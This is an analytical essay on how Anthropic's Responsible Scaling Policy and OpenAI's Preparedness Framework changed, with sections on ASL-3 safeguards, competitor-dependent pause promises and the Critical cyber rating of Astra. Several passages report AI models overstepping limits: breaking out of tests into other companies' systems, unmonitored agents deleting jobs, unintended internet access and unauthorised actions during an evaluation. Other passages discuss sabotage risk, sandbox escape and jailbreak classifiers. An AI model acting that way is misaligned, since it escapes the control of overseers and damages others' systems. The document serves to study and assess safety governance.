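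The journalist Garrison Lovely noticed the promise was missing when Claude Opus 4 came out less than eight weeks later. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) reports that a company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which the policy still lacked. He also noted that the main page listing the versions did not mention the dropped promise, although a marked-up copy linked from it did.

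The promise mattered because it could have stopped a training run. Under the 2023 wording, Anthropic had to have tests for ASL-4 before training past the first signs of ASL-3. It might have written those tests in time, but after March 2025 it was no longer required to.

The second change came on 14 May, eight days before the launch, and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. This standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal a model's weights, including its own employees. The October 2024 version made an exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defined as anyone, regardless of skill, who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

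Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that stolen weights were not a large part of the danger from amateurs seeking weapons, and that the risks from a model able to do a junior researcher's work did not depend on theft. Critics answered that the new definition might cover a large share of the technical staff, and that criminals often break into systems by taking over an employee's account. They also objected that ASL-3 security would have to protect models until they neared the next set of thresholds, when their weights would be far more valuable to a thief.

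The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it could not meet it. Outsiders could not check this, and it may be wrong. For example, the company could have met the old wording with temporary measures too burdensome to keep up.

### What ASL-3 required

Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025 that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was well below this threshold but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. The company therefore decided to prepare the stronger safeguards for its next most advanced model whether or not they proved necessary.

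Opus 4 then did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and some of the outside experts who tried to misuse it found it different in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded only that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The company was still testing Opus 4 and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if the results allowed. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed at ASL-2.

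The deployment safeguards focused on "universal jailbreaks", ways of prompting that reliably get round a model's protections. A would-be weapon maker needs help with many steps over a long period, so a trick that yields one forbidden fact is much less dangerous than a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's main defence was classifiers, separate language models that read Opus 4's inputs and outputs and can block an answer while the model is still writing it. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden requests, acceptable requests on sensitive subjects, and plainly harmless requests. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower systems looked for attacks that had slipped through, outside researchers could earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and vetted users with a legitimate need could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

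Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. An employee who wanted access to model weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. The most unusual control limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, copying them out under this limit would take a long time, and security staff would have a better chance of noticing. The limits in May 2025 were preliminary, and the company still had to tighten them before they could make theft very difficult.

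Anthropic published few figures on the resources these preparations took. The classifiers needed a "moderate" amount of extra computing power and would sometimes block legitimate requests, though the company expected this to affect only a narrow range of uses. About 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related tasks, just inside the 5 to 10 per cent that the policy called for. A year earlier, Anthropic had put the share at around 8 per cent and expected it to grow. Some of the work was under way by September 2023, so the preparations spanned about twenty months, but it is unclear how much of that time was spent on them. Williams and Freund note that Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, stressed how much effort ASL-3 had required.

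Anthropic does not seem to have paused. The safeguards were ready at the launch, and Anthropic's account of the activation mentions no interruption to training. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) discussed the danger of one developer pausing for safety while others continued with weak safeguards, and said that this situation had "not yet arisen". The commitment therefore had its effect before the trigger, by giving Anthropic a strong reason to finish the safeguards in time. Anthropic's announcement gave a commercial reason as well as a safety reason for acting early. Adopting the higher standard proactively "simplifies model releases", because Anthropic would not have to delay a launch while it settled a difficult question about the model's abilities.

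This is a success for the policy, but we can't tell from it whether Anthropic would have paused if the classifiers had been six months late. Williams and Freund thought the company was unlikely ever to pause.

### If a rival crossed first

Anthropic's 2023 policy made an exception for competitors' behaviour only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. If AI could help with the defence, Anthropic might then loosen its own restrictions substantially, after consulting governments. Otherwise, it explicitly refused to use competitors as an excuse for loosening them. When judging how much danger a model added, it would not count what other companies' language models could already do, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

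A footnote in the October 2024 version added a much broader exception. If another developer crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since it would add little to the risk others were already causing. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept the clause. Anthropic continued to measure a model's danger against what people could do with the online resources of 2023, so a rival's progress could change how Anthropic responded to the danger but not how dangerous it judged the model to be.

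Williams and Freund conclude that all of the policy's commitments were conditional in principle from then on. However, Anthropic activated ASL-3 without using the clause.

The footnote looks a little like a brinkmanship threat, since Anthropic and a competitor would then both be running dangerous models with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic presented it as a way to avoid being left behind, and the only outside party it planned to pressure was the American government. A reckless competitor might even have welcomed the news that Anthropic would relax its safeguards too.

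### Learning or giving ground

Anthropic says it was learning. It had said from the start that it would be "building the airplane while flying it", and in 2023 nobody had run a policy like this. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explained the February 2026 rewrite the same way. That rewrite made the stronger safeguards depend on what competitors do. In the comments on the post, he wrote that he had always seen the original policy as a first version, and that other large projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition.

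Karnofsky's critics said they had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, but not to give up its promise to pause. One recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself bound before he heard the Sirens. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

Anthropic also denies that it can change the policy whenever it likes. Its spokesperson told Lovely that every change needs the approval of the board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company to account. Lovely pointed out that the trust seemed to be behind schedule. It was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors. Any commitment of this kind has the more general problem that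 its own author can amend it.

What Anthropic had learned before each change helps show whether the change was justified. A company has good reason to change a threshold if it finds that a capability is less dangerous than it had feared, or that a test does not measure what it should. But it may also find that a safeguard is more expensive or awkward than it had expected, and a promise made in advance should withstand that pressure. Both kinds of discovery tend to come late, when a model is close to the threshold, so timing alone cannot show whether a change was justified.

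The changes of October 2024 seem to reflect mostly what Anthropic learned from trying to run the first system for a year. It admitted where it had fallen short, made some rules stricter and loosened others. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because of the rule that it must be able to argue that a model is safe, although nobody had shown that the model had crossed the threshold. A company that only wanted to avoid safeguards would be unlikely to have written that rule. The weakest change was downgrading the replication threshold, which Anthropic justified with a belief but no evidence.

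The two changes in the spring of 2025 are harder to defend. Each removed or relaxed a requirement that was about to apply, and if Anthropic's explanations were the whole story, it could have given them a year earlier. The insider exclusion is the more suspicious change because it narrowed a security standard days before Anthropic declared the standard met. Still, the company gave up little compared with what it had built, and critics of the change acknowledged that other developers had weaker commitments. The precedent is more worrying. If Anthropic makes one modest exception each time it approaches a threshold, the policy may end up allowing something the company would have refused at the start.

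As Williams and Freund explain, the policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. In February 2026, while version 2.2 was still in force, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The company admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed it, and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy replaced the threshold with a higher one.

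## Anthropic's 2026 policy, which depends on what competitors do

The rewrite that raised the threshold for AI research also ended Anthropic's general promise to stop when its safeguards were not ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with plans, recommendations, regular reports and three promises that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic has since revised the text four times. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest.

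### Plans, recommendations and reports

The new policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to use whatever other companies do, and separately lists those it thinks the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic uses the industry-wide safeguards to guide its planning and lobbying, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

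The lists nearly match at the weapons threshold behind ASL-3, which now covers only chemical and biological weapons. They differ for a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon of this kind. For such a model, the industry list calls for protections that even a well-funded team could not reliably bypass, and probably for security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels for protecting model weights. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request, study the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share what it learns with policymakers.

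Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades itself. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken one just because it cannot meet it. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the deadline as 1 January 2027 and the completion date as 6 October 2026. A dated goal can get engineers to finish work, which Anthropic counts among the main successes of its old policy, but missing this deadline would not have required Anthropic to delay any model.

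The third new element is a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic explains what its models can do, how it protects them, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic has to acknowledge any significant danger its models pose, even when other companies' models are just as dangerous.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because of a collective action problem. The danger to society comes from all developers together. If one stopped to build safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. A strict rule for Anthropic alone could therefore leave the world less safe.

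In February, Anthropic gave three reasons why this problem had become pressing:

- Its tests had not given clear answers. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, which left the risk uncertain. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.
- It had hoped that governments would act as models crossed thresholds, and they had moved slowly.
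- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. RAND itself describes its top security level, meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it decided against writing the later safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, because doing so would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

The argument against pausing alone depends on how much other developers would slow down if Anthropic stopped. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepts that they would slow somewhat, conceding in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz lists some of the ways this happens in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August 2026 report: competitors train their models on Claude's answers and use Claude in their own development, Anthropic's research spreads to them,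 and its success attracts investment to the whole field. A pause by the leading company would temporarily weaken each of these effects, so the argument better suits a company in the middle of the pack. Anthropic seems to accept this, because the strictest of its three promises about competitors applies when it is ahead.

### Three promises about competitors

The promises are in Appendix A of the policy, and the first two apply only to a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed and the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if computing power and better methods would normally multiply models' effective size by nine in a year, the doubled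 rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), not 18.

In July, Anthropic clarified that overall progress has to speed up for a model to count as highly capable under this test. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate but AI doing research kept it at normal, the model would not qualify, even though AI had doubled the speed of progress compared with a world without it. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might simply continue, whereas it wants to catch the start of a runaway acceleration.

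The first promise applies when Anthropic is clearly in the lead, meaning that it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then delay both development and release until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This duty never begins if the evidence about competitors is unclear, and it ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, even if it has only become unsure. Anthropic therefore has to judge its own model correctly and know how far every serious competitor has got with models that outsiders have never seen.

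The second promise applies when competitors are ahead or close behind, but careful. It requires Anthropic to have strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed those companies' overall protection, as far as it can judge, and delay development and release until it does. The promise doesn't bind Anthropic if even one of these competitors has poor safeguards, or has excellent safeguards but keeps them secret.

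The third promise applies to any model, but is weaker. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard against one of the main risks, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but does not have to delay anything while it does so. Suppose a competitor halves the number of successful jailbreaks with a filter that uses 2 per cent more computing power. Anthropic would need strong evidence that the filter works and a comparison of the competitor's costs with its own. If the competitor publishes how well the filter works but not what it costs, Anthropic may not be able to tell whether the promise applies.

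Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to decide whether one of these situations exists and will have to use its judgment. In all three, however, its commitments apply only if it has strong or clear evidence. Uncertainty about competitors therefore makes the policy less strict, whereas uncertainty about a model made the old policy stricter.

The promises also do not cover the situation that originally worried Anthropic, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic may pause in that situation, but the appendix does not require it to.

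### A delay that runs out

Suppose that in January Anthropic finishes a highly capable model and has clear evidence that its nearest competitor is ten months behind. Anthropic cannot yet argue that the risk is contained, and expects to need six months to build the safeguards. The first promise applies, so Anthropic stops further development and does not release the model. The policy does not define a "significant" lead, but suppose Anthropic sets the threshold at three months.

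| Start of | Safeguard work left | Competitor's model expected in | Duty to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6 months | 10 months | Yes |
| March | 4 months | 8 months | Yes |
| April | 3 months | 2 months | No longer under the first promise |

Without surprises, Anthropic would have finished the safeguard work in July, with four months to spare. But in April it learns that the competitor has found a better training method and will have a similar model by June. This cuts Anthropic's lead to two months, and the first promise lapses with half of the work still to do.

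If Anthropic has strong evidence that the competitor's safeguards are good, and no other company is close, the second promise applies and Anthropic must keep delaying until its own safeguards are as good. If the competitor's safeguards are poor, or Anthropic cannot tell how good they are, it may start again in April. The duty to delay therefore ends in the more dangerous of the two cases.

Even without a surprise, a delay reduces the lead it depends on. If Anthropic starts ten months ahead and the duty to delay ends when its lead falls to three months, the duty can last seven months at most, so safeguards that took eight months would not be ready in time. A competitor that wanted Anthropic to stay paused would also have a reason to hide its progress. Anthropic knows this, so it is harder for Anthropic to be sure that nobody else is close.

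Under these rules, a competitor that keeps going releases Anthropic from a promise but faces no penalty, whereas Schelling's threats were meant to make continuing worse for the other side. The second promise is more like the assurance game, because Anthropic offers to hold back if it can be sure that everyone else is being careful. The offer gives competitors some reason to demonstrate their safeguards only if they care whether Anthropic holds back.

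### Who approves a decision based on marginal risk

In the example, Anthropic might want to resume because the competitor is about to create the same danger anyway. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to what other developers' systems already cause. The policy has a special procedure for such arguments.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and decide what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. When Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and relies partly on this argument, it must also:

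- compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors;
- explain how the comparison affected its decision;
- describe the benefits of continuing;
- say what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

This is a real check, since the two people who run the policy cannot make the decision alone, but it has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic needs the argument from marginal risk only if it thinks the risk is high, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on that assessment. Second, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing to go public.

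Outside reviewers have a smaller role. Anthropic must commission an external review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request one, but it did not for the August report.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic intended only for internal use. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. OpenAI announced a few days later that it was pausing some of its work.

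Anthropic supports its view with a long chain of argument. For instance, it makes eight claims about the danger that a model might sabotage its work, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment showing up in many situations would very probably have come to light, and that the company would probably catch or limit most of the remaining harm. It rated this risk as low, up from "very low" in February, after several security incidents. It also concluded that the benefits of continuing to develop AI outweighed the risks.

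The policy provides a simpler reason why no pause was required. Only the first two promises in Appendix A can require one, and both apply only if Anthropic has a highly capable model. Anthropic judged that it did not have one, so it would not have had to delay under Appendix A even if its safeguards had been worse.

One of Anthropic's tests measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, and Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85. According to an article carried by the trading platform Webull, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. Anthropic did not think that this had doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests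 had become too easy to show further improvement.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the "early warning threshold", apparently the doubling of AI progress that would make a model highly capable. Earlier that year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

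Even if the models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would probably not have had to delay anything. OpenAI had a powerful unreleased model, so Anthropic could hardly have shown that nobody else was close. It would also have been difficult to show that every competitor had contained the risk, because in July OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems.

These reviews are some of the best outside evidence about the policy, but Anthropic set limits on them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have stopped its publication or removed any of its text. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November review, METR had access to much more non-public information and the right to reveal whether Anthropic had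 removed anything.

One condition is that Anthropic must follow its own safeguards, and the August report records several failures to do so. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for disclosing them and highlights one in which a labelling mistake left conversations with outside contractors unprotected by the biological classifiers for almost a year, affecting about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. In another, an employee's agent started further agents on a system with very sensitive resources, and nobody was monitoring them. They were noticed only after they deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review.

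Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, discusses three cases in which models got into real computer systems, as well as unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 during a UK AI Security Institute test. The next day, International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reported that the company was pausing some training and evaluations. Anthropic therefore chose a limited pause within weeks of saying that none was required.

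### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics say Anthropic gave up the most important part of the policy as its models approached the levels at which it might have had to stop. Mowshowitz accepts that a developer should sometimes relax its rules when it has good evidence. But he thinks it should honour a threshold even when crossing it doesn't seem to count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why it doesn't. He now expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, Anthropic will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing.

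Anthropic has given him some grounds for this. It revised the definition of automated research in April and again in July. In May it narrowed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to models that can replace scarce experts. Mowshowitz considers that a reasonable main concern but worries that the narrower threshold may exclude other routes to a weapon. Each change has a plausible explanation, but outsiders still have to judge Anthropic against a standard that it keeps changing.

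Anthropic says that it was learning and that it wanted to be open about the problems before it reached the higher levels. It also points to what the old version achieved, including the classifiers and similar frameworks at other companies. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about earlier promises, but that is not a full answer, because the opening line of version 2.2 was public and contained no exception for competitors, although a later footnote did.

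Amodei defends the company by writing that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that responsible practices spread when competitors see them attract staff and customers. He thinks a general stop to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that if he came to believe nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop".

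"Withdrawn" describes Anthropic's promise more accurately than "broken", because the company changed the policy openly and does not seem to have trained a model in breach of the version then in force. The result is much the same for anyone who had relied on Anthropic to stop, and the critics are right that the most important commitment has gone. Anthropic has a good case that it could not have kept every part of that commitment on its own, but a weaker case for dropping all of it, since it could have kept a shorter pause or one that applied only to release.

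Anthropic has since been more cautious than the policy requires. It said explicitly in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it has done so more than once. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Despite his criticism, Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic has so far made good decisions about what to release and when.

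The policy may be starting to take effect. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reported that Anthropic had activated part of it. If this means that Anthropic now has a highly capable model, it has to decide whether either of the first two promises applies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a plan for a further policy on both how fast AI research should go and which models are safe to release. Pausing general release does not settle how fast research should go, because a company can keep a model from its customers and still use it for research, as Anthropic was already doing with Model 2.

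## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the delay of Astra

Withholding a model from customers does little to reduce the risks inside the company, such as someone stealing the model or the model breaking into other systems by itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore requires safeguards during development for any model at the level it calls Critical, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI wrote this rule before it had a model dangerous enough to need it. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its model Astra might be at the Critical level and stopped part of its work on it.

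### High and Critical

OpenAI published the Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has a High threshold, for a model that makes an existing danger considerably worse, and a Critical threshold, for a model that creates a new kind of danger. In biology, for example, a High model could help a novice make a known weapon, while a Critical model could help an expert invent a highly dangerous new one.

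OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a High model. It must also secure the model against theft during development and, if the model is High in cybersecurity, guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. The requirement to reduce the whole risk of severe harm to an acceptable level during development applies only to Critical models.

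A High model does most of its potential damage through outside users, so OpenAI can prevent much of it at release. A Critical cyber model could do damage before release. A dishonest employee or a thief might use it to attack military or industrial systems, or the model might attack OpenAI's own infrastructure. The Framework warns that a model able to get past its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in) and its monitors could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

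A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it passes either of two tests. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one with extra protection. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. Neither test includes a number, so someone has to judge whether a model has passed, including how many systems count as "many".

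That judgment starts with the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders who review the test results and recommend what to do. The chief executive, or a delegate, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for a year at a time and can act without them, and under the Framework the group cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the Framework follow the same process, so the chief executive, who would have to explain an expensive halt to investors, can also rewrite the rule that requires it. Anthropic at least needs its board's approval to change its equivalent policy.

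If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had specified none in 2025, and said it expected to update the Framework before any model reached that threshold. The requirement is looser than it looks, because the halt ends when OpenAI has written the standard. Another passage requires safeguards that work during development, but OpenAI decides how well they have to work. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the Framework "isn't much of a commitment".

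### If a rival is less careful

The Framework has its own clause on marginal risk. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in one area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
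- keeps its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it.

The last condition is important, and Anthropic's footnote of October 2024 did not include it. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, and two careful developers score 8 while a careless one scores 3. Under OpenAI's rule, both careful developers could drop to just above 3. Neither could use the other as its excuse, so if every developer followed the rule, none would start lowering its safeguards. But one careless developer that doesn't follow the rule is enough to start the decline, and the careful companies could then end up only slightly better than the worst.

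The condition about overall risk should be easier to meet for misuse than for accidents. An attacker who can already use a rival's unguarded model gains little from OpenAI's, but a model that escapes its test environment adds a new danger however careless the rival has been. The clause should therefore be harder to use at Critical, where the model's own behaviour is a large part of the concern, though its wording covers both levels.

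The clause still appears to be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate document on its legal duties and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It rated Astra under the same Framework in September and does not seem to have published a replacement since. There is no sign that OpenAI has used the clause. It would have to announce that it was doing so, so its silence is fairly good evidence that it has not. Its published case for releasing Astra also relies on its own safeguards.

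However, a rival's behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. Under the Framework, the Safety Advisory Group should consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and none of the three conditions applies to this factor. Anthropic had released a version of Mythos, its most capable cyber model, in June. Outsiders cannot tell whether this made OpenAI's leaders more comfortable about releasing Astra.

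Other developers differ mainly in what they promise to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve policies, of which nine had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development. Meta, for example, promised to stop developing a model if it could not reduce the model's critical risk. Anthropic has since made its own promise depend on what its competitors do.

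### Four weeks in August

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. It released that model and its successors, strengthening the safeguards each time. Its models went from High to the next threshold, Critical, in six months, which is half the longest interval the Framework allows between reviews.

OpenAI made the decision on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It introduced stricter isolation, encryption of the model's weights and closer monitoring, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios, which OpenAI told first, wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed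 to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's rating | What stopped or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| February | First model treated as High | Releases continued with stronger safeguards |
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical for Astra | Astra work below the new security standard stopped |
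| 18 August | Unchanged | Many Astra workloads still paused; largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Unchanged | Large training run restarted |
| 1 September | Critical confirmed | Some small experimental runs still on hold |
| 3 September | Critical | Public release, with restricted access to advanced cyber abilities |

The large run used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI restarted it four days before confirming that Astra was Critical. The company had already been applying its strictest security rules to Astra since 7 August, so the confirmation added little to them.

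It is hard to say how much of the delay the threshold caused. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in OpenAI's research. The threshold did at least lead OpenAI to expand its monitoring. After the incident, OpenAI had required monitoring of training and tests in which its stronger models used tools. On 7 August it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools, citing the possible Critical rating.

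The partial pause also does not quite match the Framework's instruction to halt development. OpenAI let work that met its new security rules continue while it was still defining the rules for other work. Its best defence is that the halt applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and in August OpenAI knew only that Astra might have reached it. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it could argue that suitable safeguards were in place. That is a reasonable way to run a laboratory, but a reader of the 2025 text might still have expected all work to stop on 7 August except what was needed to make Astra safe.

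OpenAI also did not update the Framework before a model reached Critical, although it had said it expected to. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting it on 18 August, eleven days after the trigger.

### How strong is the evidence that Astra is Critical?

OpenAI's 1 September explanation, *Path to Astra* (2026), starts with a benchmark in which a model has to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra got a perfect score, but this shows less than it seems to because the flaws were already public and Astra might have learned about them in training. In one task, it failed to use the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled.

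OpenAI therefore built a second test from twenty serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used far less computation. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more detail on the most relevant evidence, which comes from trials on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, along with ordinary research tools, and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating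 system within 12 hours.

These trials fit the first Critical test closely, except for the word "many". A browser and an operating system are important targets, but they are only two. An outside evaluator, the security company Irregular, tried Astra on a wider range and got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used serious unknown flaws. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by difficulty:

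| Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The labels are an imperfect guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Even so, a company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have cited the bottom row and Irregular's finding about hardened targets, but OpenAI did not. Although a Critical rating also advertises how powerful a model is, this one had drawbacks that OpenAI could have avoided by rating Astra High.

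The evidence that Astra meets the second Critical test, which is about whole attacks, is weaker. Irregular gave the models ten scenarios in which they had to carry out a long attack from start to finish, adapting when a step failed. Astra solved nine at least once, with an average success rate of 59 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved six, with an average of 27 per cent. But the test also requires new strategies and hardened targets, and success in these scenarios does not by itself establish either.

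Irregular tested Astra in closed environments without public internet access. The results therefore show what Astra can do in a laboratory, which is the right thing to measure for a capability threshold, but not how often a criminal using the public version would succeed against a company monitoring its network.

### How good are the safeguards?

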